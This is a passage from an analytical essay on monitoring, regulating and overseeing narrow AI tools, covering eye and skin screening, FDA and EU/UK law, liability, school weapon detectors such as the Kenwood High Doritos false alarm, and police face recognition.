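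Such a plan should compare each new version with both the version in the original trial and the previous version. Otherwise, five updates that each lose one point of sensitivity could all pass a test that allows a loss of two points, and together lower a tool's sensitivity from 87% to 82%. Clinics also need to know when an update happens. A new version may need a new threshold, as the tuberculosis software in South Africa and Lesotho showed, and 600 clean cases from the old version are little evidence of how the new one performs.

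### How often hospitals check their tools

The best figures on monitoring come from a 2024 survey of US hospitals. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic records. Of these, 79% said they evaluated or monitored at least some of it after introducing it, and 58% said they did so for all or most of it. Another 18% did not know, even though the survey went to the person at each hospital who knew most about its health IT.

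These figures may make hospitals' monitoring look better than it is, because hospitals described their own practice and only 51% responded. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to adjust for differences in features such as size and location, but hospitals that monitor their tools may still have been more willing to answer. The survey also covered billing and scheduling software, and a hospital could answer "yes" without ever checking a patient whom a tool had cleared.

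Smaller studies of radiology are less reassuring. In the interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, ten participants were not monitoring their AI tools, mostly because the tools were not yet widely used. Others compared the software's results with radiology reports by hand. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, published in September 2026, describes monitoring as often manual, reactive and ad hoc. The Mayo Clinic has deployed 17 of its own algorithms. When Cook, Klug and colleagues set out to improve monitoring there, they found few published accounts of practical experience (*State of the AI*, 2026).

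Professional bodies have begun to set standards. ACR's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* calls on hospitals to keep a list of their AI tools with each one's version and intended use, test each tool locally before introducing it, and watch for drift. It also calls on them to set stop rules by deciding in advance what result would make them switch a tool off. In the UK, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* advises departments to make one person responsible for monitoring and for reporting regularly to the clinical director.

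ACR also runs a national registry, Assess-AI, which uses a language model to extract findings from radiology reports and compares them with the AI tool's results. Hospitals have been slow to join. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that four health systems were fully connected and dozens more were preparing to join. Using radiology reports makes monitoring much cheaper, but it requires a radiologist to have written one. The registry can show when a radiologist disagrees with a stroke alert, but not when software wrongly clears an X-ray that nobody reads.

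## What the law requires of the tool and of the person

Hospitals monitor their AI tools mostly by choice, but binding law applies at two other points. In the United States, medical device law requires manufacturers to show what a tool can do before they sell it. In Europe, data protection law restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone. Some of these laws are less strict about tools that do little or that leave the decision to a person, so their effect depends heavily on what counts as a narrow tool and as an involved human.

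To compare the rules, suppose a tool flags cases and a clerk must approve each flag before anything happens. Formally, a person makes every decision, but the clerk spends about five seconds on each flag and has not rejected one in a year.

### Special controls for eye-screening software

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. A class III device needs premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must show that the device itself is safe and effective. For most class II devices, the manufacturer files a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Many class II devices must also meet special controls, which are requirements for a specific type of device. When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it created a new class II type with its own special controls, which later devices of that type must also meet.

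The controls that Innolitics reproduces require the manufacturer to give accuracy figures for every output, with a confidence interval for each figure. The manufacturer may not treat several samples from one patient as independent without good reason. If researchers photograph both eyes of 1,000 people, and each person's two eyes always give the same result, the trial has only 1,000 independent observations. Counting 2,000 would make the confidence interval about 30% too narrow.

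The manufacturer must also provide training in taking and processing good photographs, and must test how the training affects users' performance. The label must warn that advice about follow-up is critical, and must state that the device gives only a screening diagnosis, does not treat the disease and is not for finding other diseases.

These conditions give good support to premises 1 and 3, that people can count the errors and that someone has measured them in realistic conditions. They do much less to ensure follow-up. No special control requires anyone to record whether the patient saw a specialist, so a clinic where only a third of referred patients attend can still use a fully compliant device. A clinician who acts as a clerk, signing every referral unread, does not breach any of the controls either.

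### Melanoma detectors move to a lower class

In March 2026 the FDA moved a group of skin-cancer tools from class III to class II. The order, published in the Federal Register as *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices*, took effect on 24 April. The group includes MelaFind, which analyses images of the skin at several wavelengths, and Nevisense, which measures the skin's electrical resistance. Both are for dermatologists who already suspect cancer. DermaSensor belongs to a separate class II type for physicians more generally.

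The new special controls set a minimum accuracy, which the retinal controls do not. A device must flag at least 90% of lesions with a high potential to spread, unless the manufacturer can justify a lower figure on clinical grounds. Doctors must also be more accurate with the device than without it. Of these controls, this last requirement comes closest to testing premise 4, that the reviewer can catch the tool's errors, because it measures the doctor and the tool together.

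One commenter wanted the whole confidence interval for sensitivity to lie above 90%. The order does not specify this, and in small trials the lower end of the interval can be far below the measured sensitivity. For example, DermaSensor, which is not subject to this order, detected 37 of 41 melanomas and severely abnormal moles in patients aged 40 and over. That is just above 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 96%.

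The order sets no minimum for specificity and only requires manufacturers to justify the figure they report. Another commenter suggested that sensitivity and specificity should add up to more than one, which would exclude devices that do no better than chance. For example, a device that flagged 90% of all lesions at random would have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 10%, which add up to exactly one. The FDA relies instead on the requirement that doctors do better with the device, but it does not prescribe how to measure their accuracy.

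Most of the expert panel that the FDA consulted in 2022 thought there was too little information to write adequate special controls. Some medical professionals and companies objected in comments that no single test could suit such different devices, or that a wrong answer was too dangerous for the devices to be in the lower regulatory class. Supporters expected better access to skin care, and one said that doctors in Europe had used such tools for years without any harm that the commenter knew of.

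The FDA replied that the law allows it to base special controls on evidence from a single device, and that these tools only assist a doctor who has already found something suspicious. It also added the 90% minimum and required manufacturers to collect data after sales begin, though it can waive the data requirement. It expects manufacturers to enrol half the patients within two years of the study plan's approval and the rest within three, so a problem that appears only in ordinary use could take more than three years to confirm.

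These devices are now in a lower regulatory class, but their intended use remains narrow. Some commenters asked the FDA to let general practitioners use them, and it refused because it considers a trained doctor's choice of lesion important to safety. It also rejected screening and triage as uses under the order.

### When software that advises doctors escapes device law

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software for clinicians is not legally a medical device if it meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains.

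1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a continuous heart trace.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

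The eye, stroke, breast and chest tools all analyse images, and DermaSensor analyses light from the skin, so they are devices regardless of how many answers they can give. The exemption matters for tools that work from a patient's record. Sentinel, the language model that sorted readings from patients' homes, would probably not qualify, because the FDA's examples of regulated devices include software that uses daily heart-rate and oxygen readings to predict when a patient with heart failure will need hospital care.

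Until 2026, the FDA's 2022 guidance classed software as a device if it gave "a single, specific, selected output" instead of a list of options (quoted in Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*). The law firm Covington explains that the FDA had put significant weight on the statute's use of the plural "recommendations."

A tool that could output only "refer" or "do not refer" therefore faced more regulation than one that offered five options. This is the opposite of what the safety argument implies, but a doctor shown a single answer only has to agree with it rather than choose among several. Limiting a tool to a few answers makes its errors easier to count, but may also make doctors more likely to accept them.

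### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a corrected version on 29 January. Software that gives a single specific answer still fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules, a policy known as enforcement discretion. The software is still legally a device, and the FDA could withdraw the policy.

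One of the FDA's examples closely resembles a yes-or-no referral tool. The software recommends either conservative treatment or a surgical specialist for patients with chronic low back pain, and a clinician reviews the recommendation. The FDA would continue to regulate similar software for acute back pain after an injury, because the patient might need immediate treatment. The agency makes a similar distinction between software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble and software that predicts the risk in the next 24 hours.

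The FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", as both Covington and Arnold & Porter's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) point out. In the back-pain example, the software itself selects the one appropriate option, so if it selects the wrong one, the doctor sees a mistaken recommendation with no alternative beside it.

The FDA moved its discussion of automation bias from the third criterion to the fourth, though Arnold & Porter mistakenly report that the FDA removed it. The FDA now warns there that urgency makes the bias worse. At a public briefing, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials explained that urgency now counts only under the fourth criterion, although several examples in the guidance still cite both criteria.

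Enforcement discretion covers software that gives a single answer only if it meets the fourth criterion. Software for urgent decisions fails that criterion because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for its answer, so it is still regulated. Gonzalez and Newberger conclude that little has changed in practice for such software.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers seeking to meet the fourth criterion identify the intended users and patients, the information the software uses, how they developed and tested it, and any data missing for the patient. In one of the FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram does not meet the criterion, partly because the doctor cannot tell which variables influenced the suggestions.

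If the clerk were a doctor and the software displayed all this information, the software could qualify for the exemption even if the doctor never read any of it. The criterion concerns what the manufacturer intends and provides, so five-second approvals do not by themselves change the software's legal status. They might if the manufacturer had designed or sold the product for that kind of use.

### Was the old rule too strict?

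Supporters of the change argue that the old rule made software worse. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) describes the complaint that developers had to invent options even where clinical guidelines clearly recommended one course. The objection is fair, since adding bad options to a good one does not help a doctor think.

Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they question whether it now puts innovation ahead of safety. Safety seems the stronger concern, since software that gives doctors risk scores or likely diagnoses can harm patients if nobody has properly validated it. The developer of the back-pain tool should still describe its validation studies to users, but the FDA will not check them before the tool goes on sale. Premise 3 therefore depends on the developer's diligence and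 on whether buyers read the studies.

The way the FDA made the change has also drawn objections. It did not ask for public comments first, which Arnold & Porter thinks could expose the guidance to a legal challenge. According to the National Law Review, the FDA had defended some of the same positions only a year earlier, when it rejected a petition against them.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* criticises the FDA for remaining too strict about urgent decisions. Doctors make such decisions all the time, and the FDA's only source on automation bias is an aeronautics paper from 2004. The newer experiments with mammograms would have been better evidence that doctors follow wrong advice, but they did not test whether time pressure makes doctors more likely to do so, and therefore do not fully support the FDA's position on urgency.

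### The petition to skip premarket review

In October 2025 the radiology company Harrison.ai asked the FDA for a different kind of exemption, which would let experienced manufacturers sell some new radiology software without a premarket notification. The petition covered software that detects or diagnoses possible disease on scans, and triage software such as stroke alerts. A manufacturer would qualify if the FDA had already cleared a similar product of its own, but for new triage software, that earlier product would also have to be triage software.

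Manufacturers would still have had to meet the existing special controls. They would also have had to monitor performance after sale and supply only sites that trained their users. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai argues that the US could be short of 42,000 radiologists by 2033, while AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks there. The company blames regulation for the low figure. Cost and doubts about usefulness may also contribute.

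The American College of Radiology's *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026) collects radiologists' concerns and proposes conditions in case the FDA agrees to the petition. Many radiologists thought a manufacturer's success with one product did not show that it could build a good product for another part of the body. They also feared the work of checking software would shift to hospitals and clinics, which receive no dedicated payment for it. Small practices would probably have to trust the manufacturer.

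The College wanted public summaries of each exempt product and its results after sale. It also wanted manufacturers to sell only to sites that joined an independent national registry. This would have made it easier to detect a decline in performance, though the College runs such a registry and would have gained from the requirement. RSNA, the radiology society, objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products as well as small changes to old ones.

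The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the agency had received more than 45 comments, and Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that most opposed the petition. Manufacturers therefore still need clearance for each new product of these types. The FDA suggested that they use change control plans for future updates instead.

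The FDA's best evidence came from its own files. Over several years, it had put every notification under one product code on hold, each time partly because of problems with performance tests or results. Many of these notifications came from manufacturers with an earlier authorisation. A hold does not mean a product was unsafe, but this record is hard to reconcile with the idea that one clearance makes later reviews unnecessary.

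Harrison.ai also claimed in its petition that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software less safe or effective. The FDA disagreed, because a doctor often does not know a patient's true condition when the software gives its answer. In breast screening, it may take a biopsy to distinguish a correct flag from a false alarm. Harrison.ai assumed premise 4, and the FDA was right not to accept it without evidence.

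Generative AI may require different rules. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it and asked for views on how to assess them before and after sale.

### When European law treats a decision as the machine's

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refused loan is a typical example. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation relying on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their views and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for health data.

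Because the rule covers decisions that are "solely" automated, an organization might try to avoid it by having a clerk approve them. European data protection authorities rejected this in guidance they adopted in 2018. Under that guidance, the review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. On that reading, decisions that a clerk merely approves are still solely automated.

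This may be hard to prove in less extreme cases. If 98% of a tool's flags are correct, a perfect reviewer would approve 980 out of 1,000. A clerk who approved all 1,000 would differ in only 20 cases, so a high approval rate proves little by itself. The time the clerk spends on each case, or how the clerk responds to deliberately inserted errors, would be better evidence.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to some organisations that only supply a score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. Someone who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain their score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

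The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, since the lender might be unable to explain the score and the agency would have no duty under Article 22 to justify it. If a clerk at the lender followed every score, that would be strong evidence that the lender draws strongly on them. The judgment does not specify how often a lender must depart from the scores to avoid drawing strongly on them.

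The ruling's reach beyond credit agencies is also uncertain. SCHUFA produced scores from its own records for its own business. When a company only runs software for a hospital, using the hospital's data and following its instructions, the hospital may be responsible for the decision instead.

Article 22 works best when people know that a decision has gone against them. Someone refused a loan has a reason to complain, but a patient wrongly told "not detected" has received what looks like good news and is unlikely to contest it. Even if a court accepted that this answer was a decision with significant effects, the right to human review would probably go unused in the cases where it mattered most.

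### The British test of meaningful involvement

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules have applied since February 2026. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When judging whether human involvement was meaningful, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone.

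The clerk would probably fail this test too. The Act sets no minimum time for a review, but a person who takes five seconds and never disagrees seems to contribute little.

However, the consequences are milder in Britain than in the EU. British organisations may now take most significant decisions by machine, provided they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data. An organisation that admitted its clerk added nothing to the decision could therefore often remove the clerk and offer a proper review to anyone who asked. This might give reviewers more time for each case, which would be an improvement, but it wouldn't help people who don't realise something has gone wrong.

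### Narrow tasks and human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has special rules for systems on its high-risk list, which includes those for assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding who receives public benefits. Under Article 6(3), a system on the list can be exempt from these rules if it does not pose a significant risk, for instance because it performs only "a narrow procedural task". The Act's examples of such tasks are sorting documents into categories and detecting duplicate applications. A system can also qualify for the exemption if it only improves work that a person has finished, checks past decisions for unusual patterns, or prepares material for an assessment.

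Having few possible answers does not make a tool narrow in this sense. Software that answers "grant" or "refuse" to a loan application may determine the result. It would also have to evaluate the applicant, and a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if a clerk approves its answer.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the developers of high-risk systems to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

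The clerk could meet several of these conditions on paper, with a training certificate and a working "reject" button. But an organisation that allows only five seconds per case would struggle to show that it had provided the necessary support. Article 14 does not set a minimum review time or require organisations to measure how many errors their reviewers catch. Without that measurement, a regulator may find it hard to distinguish a good reviewer from the clerk.

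A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration and border authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

Adding a second reviewer helps little unless both reviewers actually check the matches. If two clerks each reject only 5% of false matches, about 90% (0.95 × 0.95) will pass both checks, even if the clerks' errors are independent.

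The Act as passed in 2024 applies Articles 6(3) and 14 to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules for those uses until December 2027 at the latest. The articles therefore bind a lender in December 2026 unless that postponement has become law. For AI in medical devices, the original date was August 2027, so Article 14 does not yet apply to an eye-screening tool, with or without the postponement. The GDPR and the new British rules already apply.

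### Who is liable when the unreviewed answer is wrong?

Suppose an eye-screening tool clears a patient who has serious retinopathy, and the patient loses vision before the next test. No doctor looked at the photographs, so the patient can't accuse one of misreading them, but could sue the clinic or the manufacturer.

In the United States, a negligence claim against the clinic would depend on whether its staff acted reasonably. The claim would be fairly strong if they used the tool on a patient whom the label excludes, or sent someone home after "no result" without a retest or referral. It would be much weaker if they followed the label. Because there is no settled rule about AI, a court would have to decide whether it was reasonable to rely on an authorised device.

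A claim against the manufacturer has a different weakness. The label already discloses that the software misses some cases, so one miss does not prove that the product is defective. The claim would be stronger if the software missed many more cases than the label stated, but hardly anyone measures this after sale.

The patient would also have to show that a correct answer would have made a difference. The defence could point out that many patients who are correctly referred never attend follow-up. Evidence that this patient usually kept appointments would help counter that, but poor follow-up in general could still make it harder to win compensation for a miss.

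The American Medical Association adopted a policy in 2019 that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its errors and carry suitable insurance. This is sensible when no one reviews the tool's answer, because the developer chose the threshold and knows most about the tool's errors. It would also give developers a financial reason to reduce misses. But the policy does not bind courts. Developers also should not have to pay when a clinic fails to refer a patient whom the tool correctly flagged.

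A device's class can also affect how easy it is to sue its manufacturer. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over the safety of devices with premarket approval. It had been more willing to allow such claims in an earlier case about a device that reached the market through a 510(k). The March 2026 order reduces the review that future melanoma detectors undergo, and could therefore make it easier to sue their manufacturers. Manufacturers might reply that the special controls are federal requirements that also bar such claims.

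Radiologists told the American College of Radiology that they were unsure how exempting a tool from premarket review might affect their liability. An exemption would not change liability law directly, but it could influence what a court expects of a careful doctor. If the FDA has not reviewed a tool, a court might expect the clinic to check it more thoroughly.

The EU is about to make claims against manufacturers easier. Its new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, provided the claimant shows this is likely. The directive covers injury but not purely financial loss, so someone wrongly refused a loan would have to rely on other laws, such as the GDPR's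 right to compensation. The Commission has dropped a separate proposal to make it easier to sue over negligent use of AI.

Many people with a valid claim will never make one, because a missed case can look like new disease. A specialist could tell which it was by re-examining the original photographs, but only if the clinic or manufacturer had kept them.

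## Weapon detection and face recognition

When software looks for guns or wanted people, a false alarm may lead to an armed stop, whereas in medicine it usually leads to a safe examination. The safety argument for this software therefore has to cover the harm that the follow-up can do.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

The public schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, have connected their security cameras to Gun Detect, Omnilert software that scans for objects resembling firearms. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, describes the intended process. If an object scores above a threshold, Omnilert staff review the images and may forward the alert to the school district. The district's safety staff then validate or cancel the alert, and should call the police only if they validate it.

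On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with three friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police department representative review the alert and cancel it |
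| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) describes the police response alleged in the students' lawsuit. At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four onto their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found no weapon. One officer thanked the boys, who are Black, for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem". The students filed the suit in November 2026, and no court has yet ruled on their claims.

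### Why a correct review did not stop the police

The reviewers reached the right answer within two minutes and had the authority to cancel the alert. They cancelled it, but other people still acted on it.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reported the findings in detail. Fifteen people received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The investigators found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the message that the alert had been canceled. The principal noticed that message only after talking to the police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

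The district says that principals receive alerts only "for awareness purposes". That is a weak safeguard, because a principal who thinks a student has a gun will want to call the police. The alert also became more alarming as people passed it on. Three reviewers had rejected the image, but the officers who drove to the school were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. They did not know that the alert had been cancelled, even though a representative of their own department had helped to cancel it. According to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the Inspector General warned that the district loses control over alerts once the police are involved.

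The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) explains that districts alert several people so that a real gun does not go unnoticed because one person is away from the phone. A few reviewers are enough for this purpose. If each of three reviewers is unavailable 10% of the time, independently of the others, all three are unavailable only 0.1% of the time. Each further recipient adds another way for a cancelled alert to reach the police. If each of 15 recipients has an independent 1% chance of acting on a cancelled alert, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^15, or 14%.

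The Inspector General recommended that the district use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, reconsider how many people receive alerts, and train school executives and police twice a year. The investigators could not confirm that the original training had reached everyone, because the district supplied no attendance logs. The district accepted the recommendations, retrained administrators in November 2025, and told them to contact the central safety office directly with any concerns.

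Training helps, but it relies on people remembering the procedure when they are frightened. A stronger fix would be to send unreviewed alerts only to the people who can validate them, and to have the police dispatcher check an alert's status with them before sending officers. That check might delay the response to a real gun by a minute, but at Kenwood the reviewers had cancelled the alert 11 minutes before the principal reported it. According to *Omnilert*, by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the students want a court to bar the district from using the software until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations.

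The Inspector General also found no racial bias, reasoning that the software considers objects, not race. But software can make more mistakes about one group without using race as an input, and investigators would have to compare false-alarm rates between groups to find out whether this software does. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if the boys had been white, which examining the software cannot answer.

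### One gun among 10,000 people

Suppose 10,000 people walk past a detector and one of them has a gun. The detector always catches the gun and has a specificity of 99%. Of the medical tools described earlier, only AI-supported mammogram reading comes close to that specificity. The detector will raise about 100 false alarms (1% of 9,999), so only about 1% of its alarms will be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, its specificity would have to be 99.99%.

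Baltimore County shows a similar pattern. According to Matthews, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software first flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. Together, these figures imply that fewer than one in 2,500 flagged objects required a call to the police.

The students' lawsuit describes more than 99% of the alerts as false positives. That is an overstatement, because some of them involved replica guns or other objects that deserved a closer look. The lawsuit also alleges that the software gave a 90% probability that there was a firearm at Kenwood. If that probability were reliable, nine out of ten alerts with the same score would involve a real gun. This is hard to reconcile with the district's record unless nearly all the other alerts had much lower scores.

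How likely a gun must be to justify a response depends on the response. Under the threshold formula, if missing a gun is 10,000 times as bad as a needless bag search, a search is worthwhile at any probability above about 0.01%. If missing a gun is only 19 times as bad as an armed stop of an innocent teenager, the probability should exceed 5% before anyone sends armed officers. With these ratios, an alarm that means a 1% chance of a gun justifies a bag search but not an armed response, so someone has to look at the image first.

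### What the scanners find and what they miss

In the summer of 2024, New York City tested walk-through scanners from the company Evolv at 20 subway stations. Mayor Eric Adams had promoted the scanners mainly as a way to find guns. CBS News reports that 2,749 police scans produced 118 false positives and found 12 knives and no guns. If the knives count as correct alarms, the scanners had a specificity of about 96%, and about 9% of their alarms were correct.

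Adams hoped every turnstile would eventually detect guns. The subway carries more than three million riders on a typical weekday, so at the pilot's rate the scanners would raise about 130,000 false alarms a day.

The absence of guns is little evidence of whether the scanners would catch one. Even if they never miss, finding zero guns in 2,749 scans is compatible with up to about one armed rider in 900. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* adds that the police did not report how long each screening took, how many officers it required or how many riders refused a search. A rider with a gun would have had a strong reason to refuse.

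Later reports include successes. KLIF's *Gun Found At McKinney High* (2026) describes a Texas student who was charged after an Evolv system detected a firearm. Carder's *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (2026) mentions a district whose AI system identified six real firearms. These detections may have prevented shootings. But even if the district's system missed no guns, six cases are so few that its true sensitivity could be as low as about 61%.

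Baltimore County had another AI alert after the one at Kenwood. Police came and found no threat, according to AI Incident Database's *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025). Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania had agreed to help train a detector that uses Wi-Fi signals. It switched the detector off after repeated false alarms, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026).

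Missed weapons are the more serious error, and no person routinely checks for them. A camera can detect only guns in view, so a gun in a school bag produces no alert. In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a 16-year-old girl. An injured student's lawsuit alleges that Omnilert's software was running but failed to identify the handgun before the shooting began. It also alleges that the company did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting and distance limit detection. No court has established these claims.

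A walk-through scanner's sensitivity setting determines how many hidden weapons it finds. In a 2024 complaint against Evolv, the US Federal Trade Commission described a school where a student brought a seven-inch knife past the scanners and stabbed another student. The school then raised the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%. Evolv settled the case without admitting wrongdoing and agreed not to make unsupported claims about what its scanners detect.

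Schools and manufacturers reasonably argue that detection counts leave out deterrence, such as when a student leaves a gun at home because of the scanners. In the Maryland study, seven of the state's 24 school districts reported that weapon detection had made schools safer, and some described a "huge deterrent effect". But a count of zero guns can mean either that a scanner deters everyone or that it does nothing. To tell which, researchers would have to compare schools with and without scanners. The Maryland Center for School Safety found no definitive research showing that these systems reduce incidents.

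Omnilert also argues that its software worked as designed at Kenwood, because it detected a possible threat and forwarded it for human review. This is a fair defence of the software, but a school that buys it also gets the response it triggers, and at Kenwood that response failed.

### A face match is only a lead

Police use face recognition in two ways. In a retrospective search, officers compare a picture of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera, with a database of known faces. In live face recognition, software compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find. In both cases, the software turns each face into a list of numbers and measures how similar the lists are.

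A retrospective face search typically returns a ranked list of candidates rather than a yes or no. Unless the software applies a strict threshold, it will always rank some face first, even if the culprit is not in the database. Police policies therefore usually treat a match as a lead that needs confirmation, much as a clinic treats a "detected" result as a reason for an eye examination.

Detectives have often sought that confirmation by showing a witness the matched photo alongside photos of other people. Both steps test whether the person resembles the culprit, so the second is not an independent check on the first. The software has searched perhaps millions of faces for the one most like the culprit's picture. If it has found an innocent lookalike, the witness is likely to make the same mistake.

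Suppose, for illustration, that a face recognition match has a 50% chance of being correct and that a witness picks out the real culprit 60% of the time. If the witness would pick an ordinary innocent suspect only 10% of the time, an identification raises the probability of guilt from 50% to 86%. If the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, it raises the probability only to 55%. A detective who assumes 86% when the correct figure is 55% will be far too confident. Phone records, fingerprints or stolen goods would provide new evidence, as an ophthalmologist's examination does after a positive eye screening.

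### Wrongful arrests and the Detroit rules

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. A face-recognition search using a still from the shop's security video had returned an old driving-licence photo of him. Detectives put the photo in a six-photo line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on the video. The contractor picked Williams, who spent about 30 hours in custody. The line-up added almost no independent evidence, because the contractor was comparing the photo with the same footage that the software had used.

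Detroit police made a similar mistake in February 2023, when they arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking committed less than three weeks earlier. The victim had picked Woodruff's photo from a line-up after a face recognition search. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, which should have prompted officers to recheck the evidence. Prosecutors dropped the case the following month.

In January 2025 the Washington Post reported that US police had wrongfully arrested at least eight people after face recognition matches. It also found that 15 police departments had arrested people based on matches without independent evidence. Eight is a minimum, because police do not always tell defendants that they used the software. Nobody knows how many searches produced a correct lead, so we cannot calculate an error rate from these arrests.

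Williams sued, and under the June 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face recognition result, or because of a line-up that directly follows one. Before they put a matched person in a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. The department must also train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and audit the cases since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

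These rules address the right problem because they require new evidence before the line-up, when it can still prevent a mistake. They do not make the line-up independent, since the witness may be looking at a lookalike. The same limitation applies when a second officer compares the same two photos, as EU law requires for some matches.

### Live face recognition in Britain

Live face recognition is the best evidence that a tool can overcome the problem of rare targets. When South Wales Police used it around the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, 2,297 of 2,470 alerts (93%) were wrong. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, reports much better results for the year to September 2025.

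| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Faces scanned | About 3.1 million |
| Alerts | 2,077 |
| False alerts | 10 |
| Arrests | 962 |

More than 99% of the face recognition alerts were correct, and only about one face in 310,000 triggered a false alert. A gun detector with the same false-alarm rate would average less than one false alarm per 30 crowds of 10,000 people. The low base rate of weapons is therefore a serious obstacle for current detectors, but a more specific detector could overcome it.

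The force argues that the cameras find wanted people who would otherwise stay free, and that an officer always decides whether to stop someone. Just under half of its alerts led to an arrest, compared with roughly one in seven ordinary stop-and-searches in England and Wales. This comparison makes the cameras look better than they are, because the police already wanted most of the people on the watchlist. Even so, replacing less accurate stops with live face recognition could reduce the number of innocent people officers search.

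The published figures do not include misses, because nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past without an alert. In a 2023 test, the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, found that the force's software recognised 89% of watchlist volunteers at a commonly used setting. The laboratory also found that false alerts became more common for Black people at lower thresholds.

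Eight of the ten people falsely flagged were Black. Ten cases are too few to estimate error rates for each group, but the pattern would be surprising if everyone were equally likely to be falsely flagged. Even if 40% of the people who passed the cameras were Black, the chance of eight or more in ten would be only about 1%.

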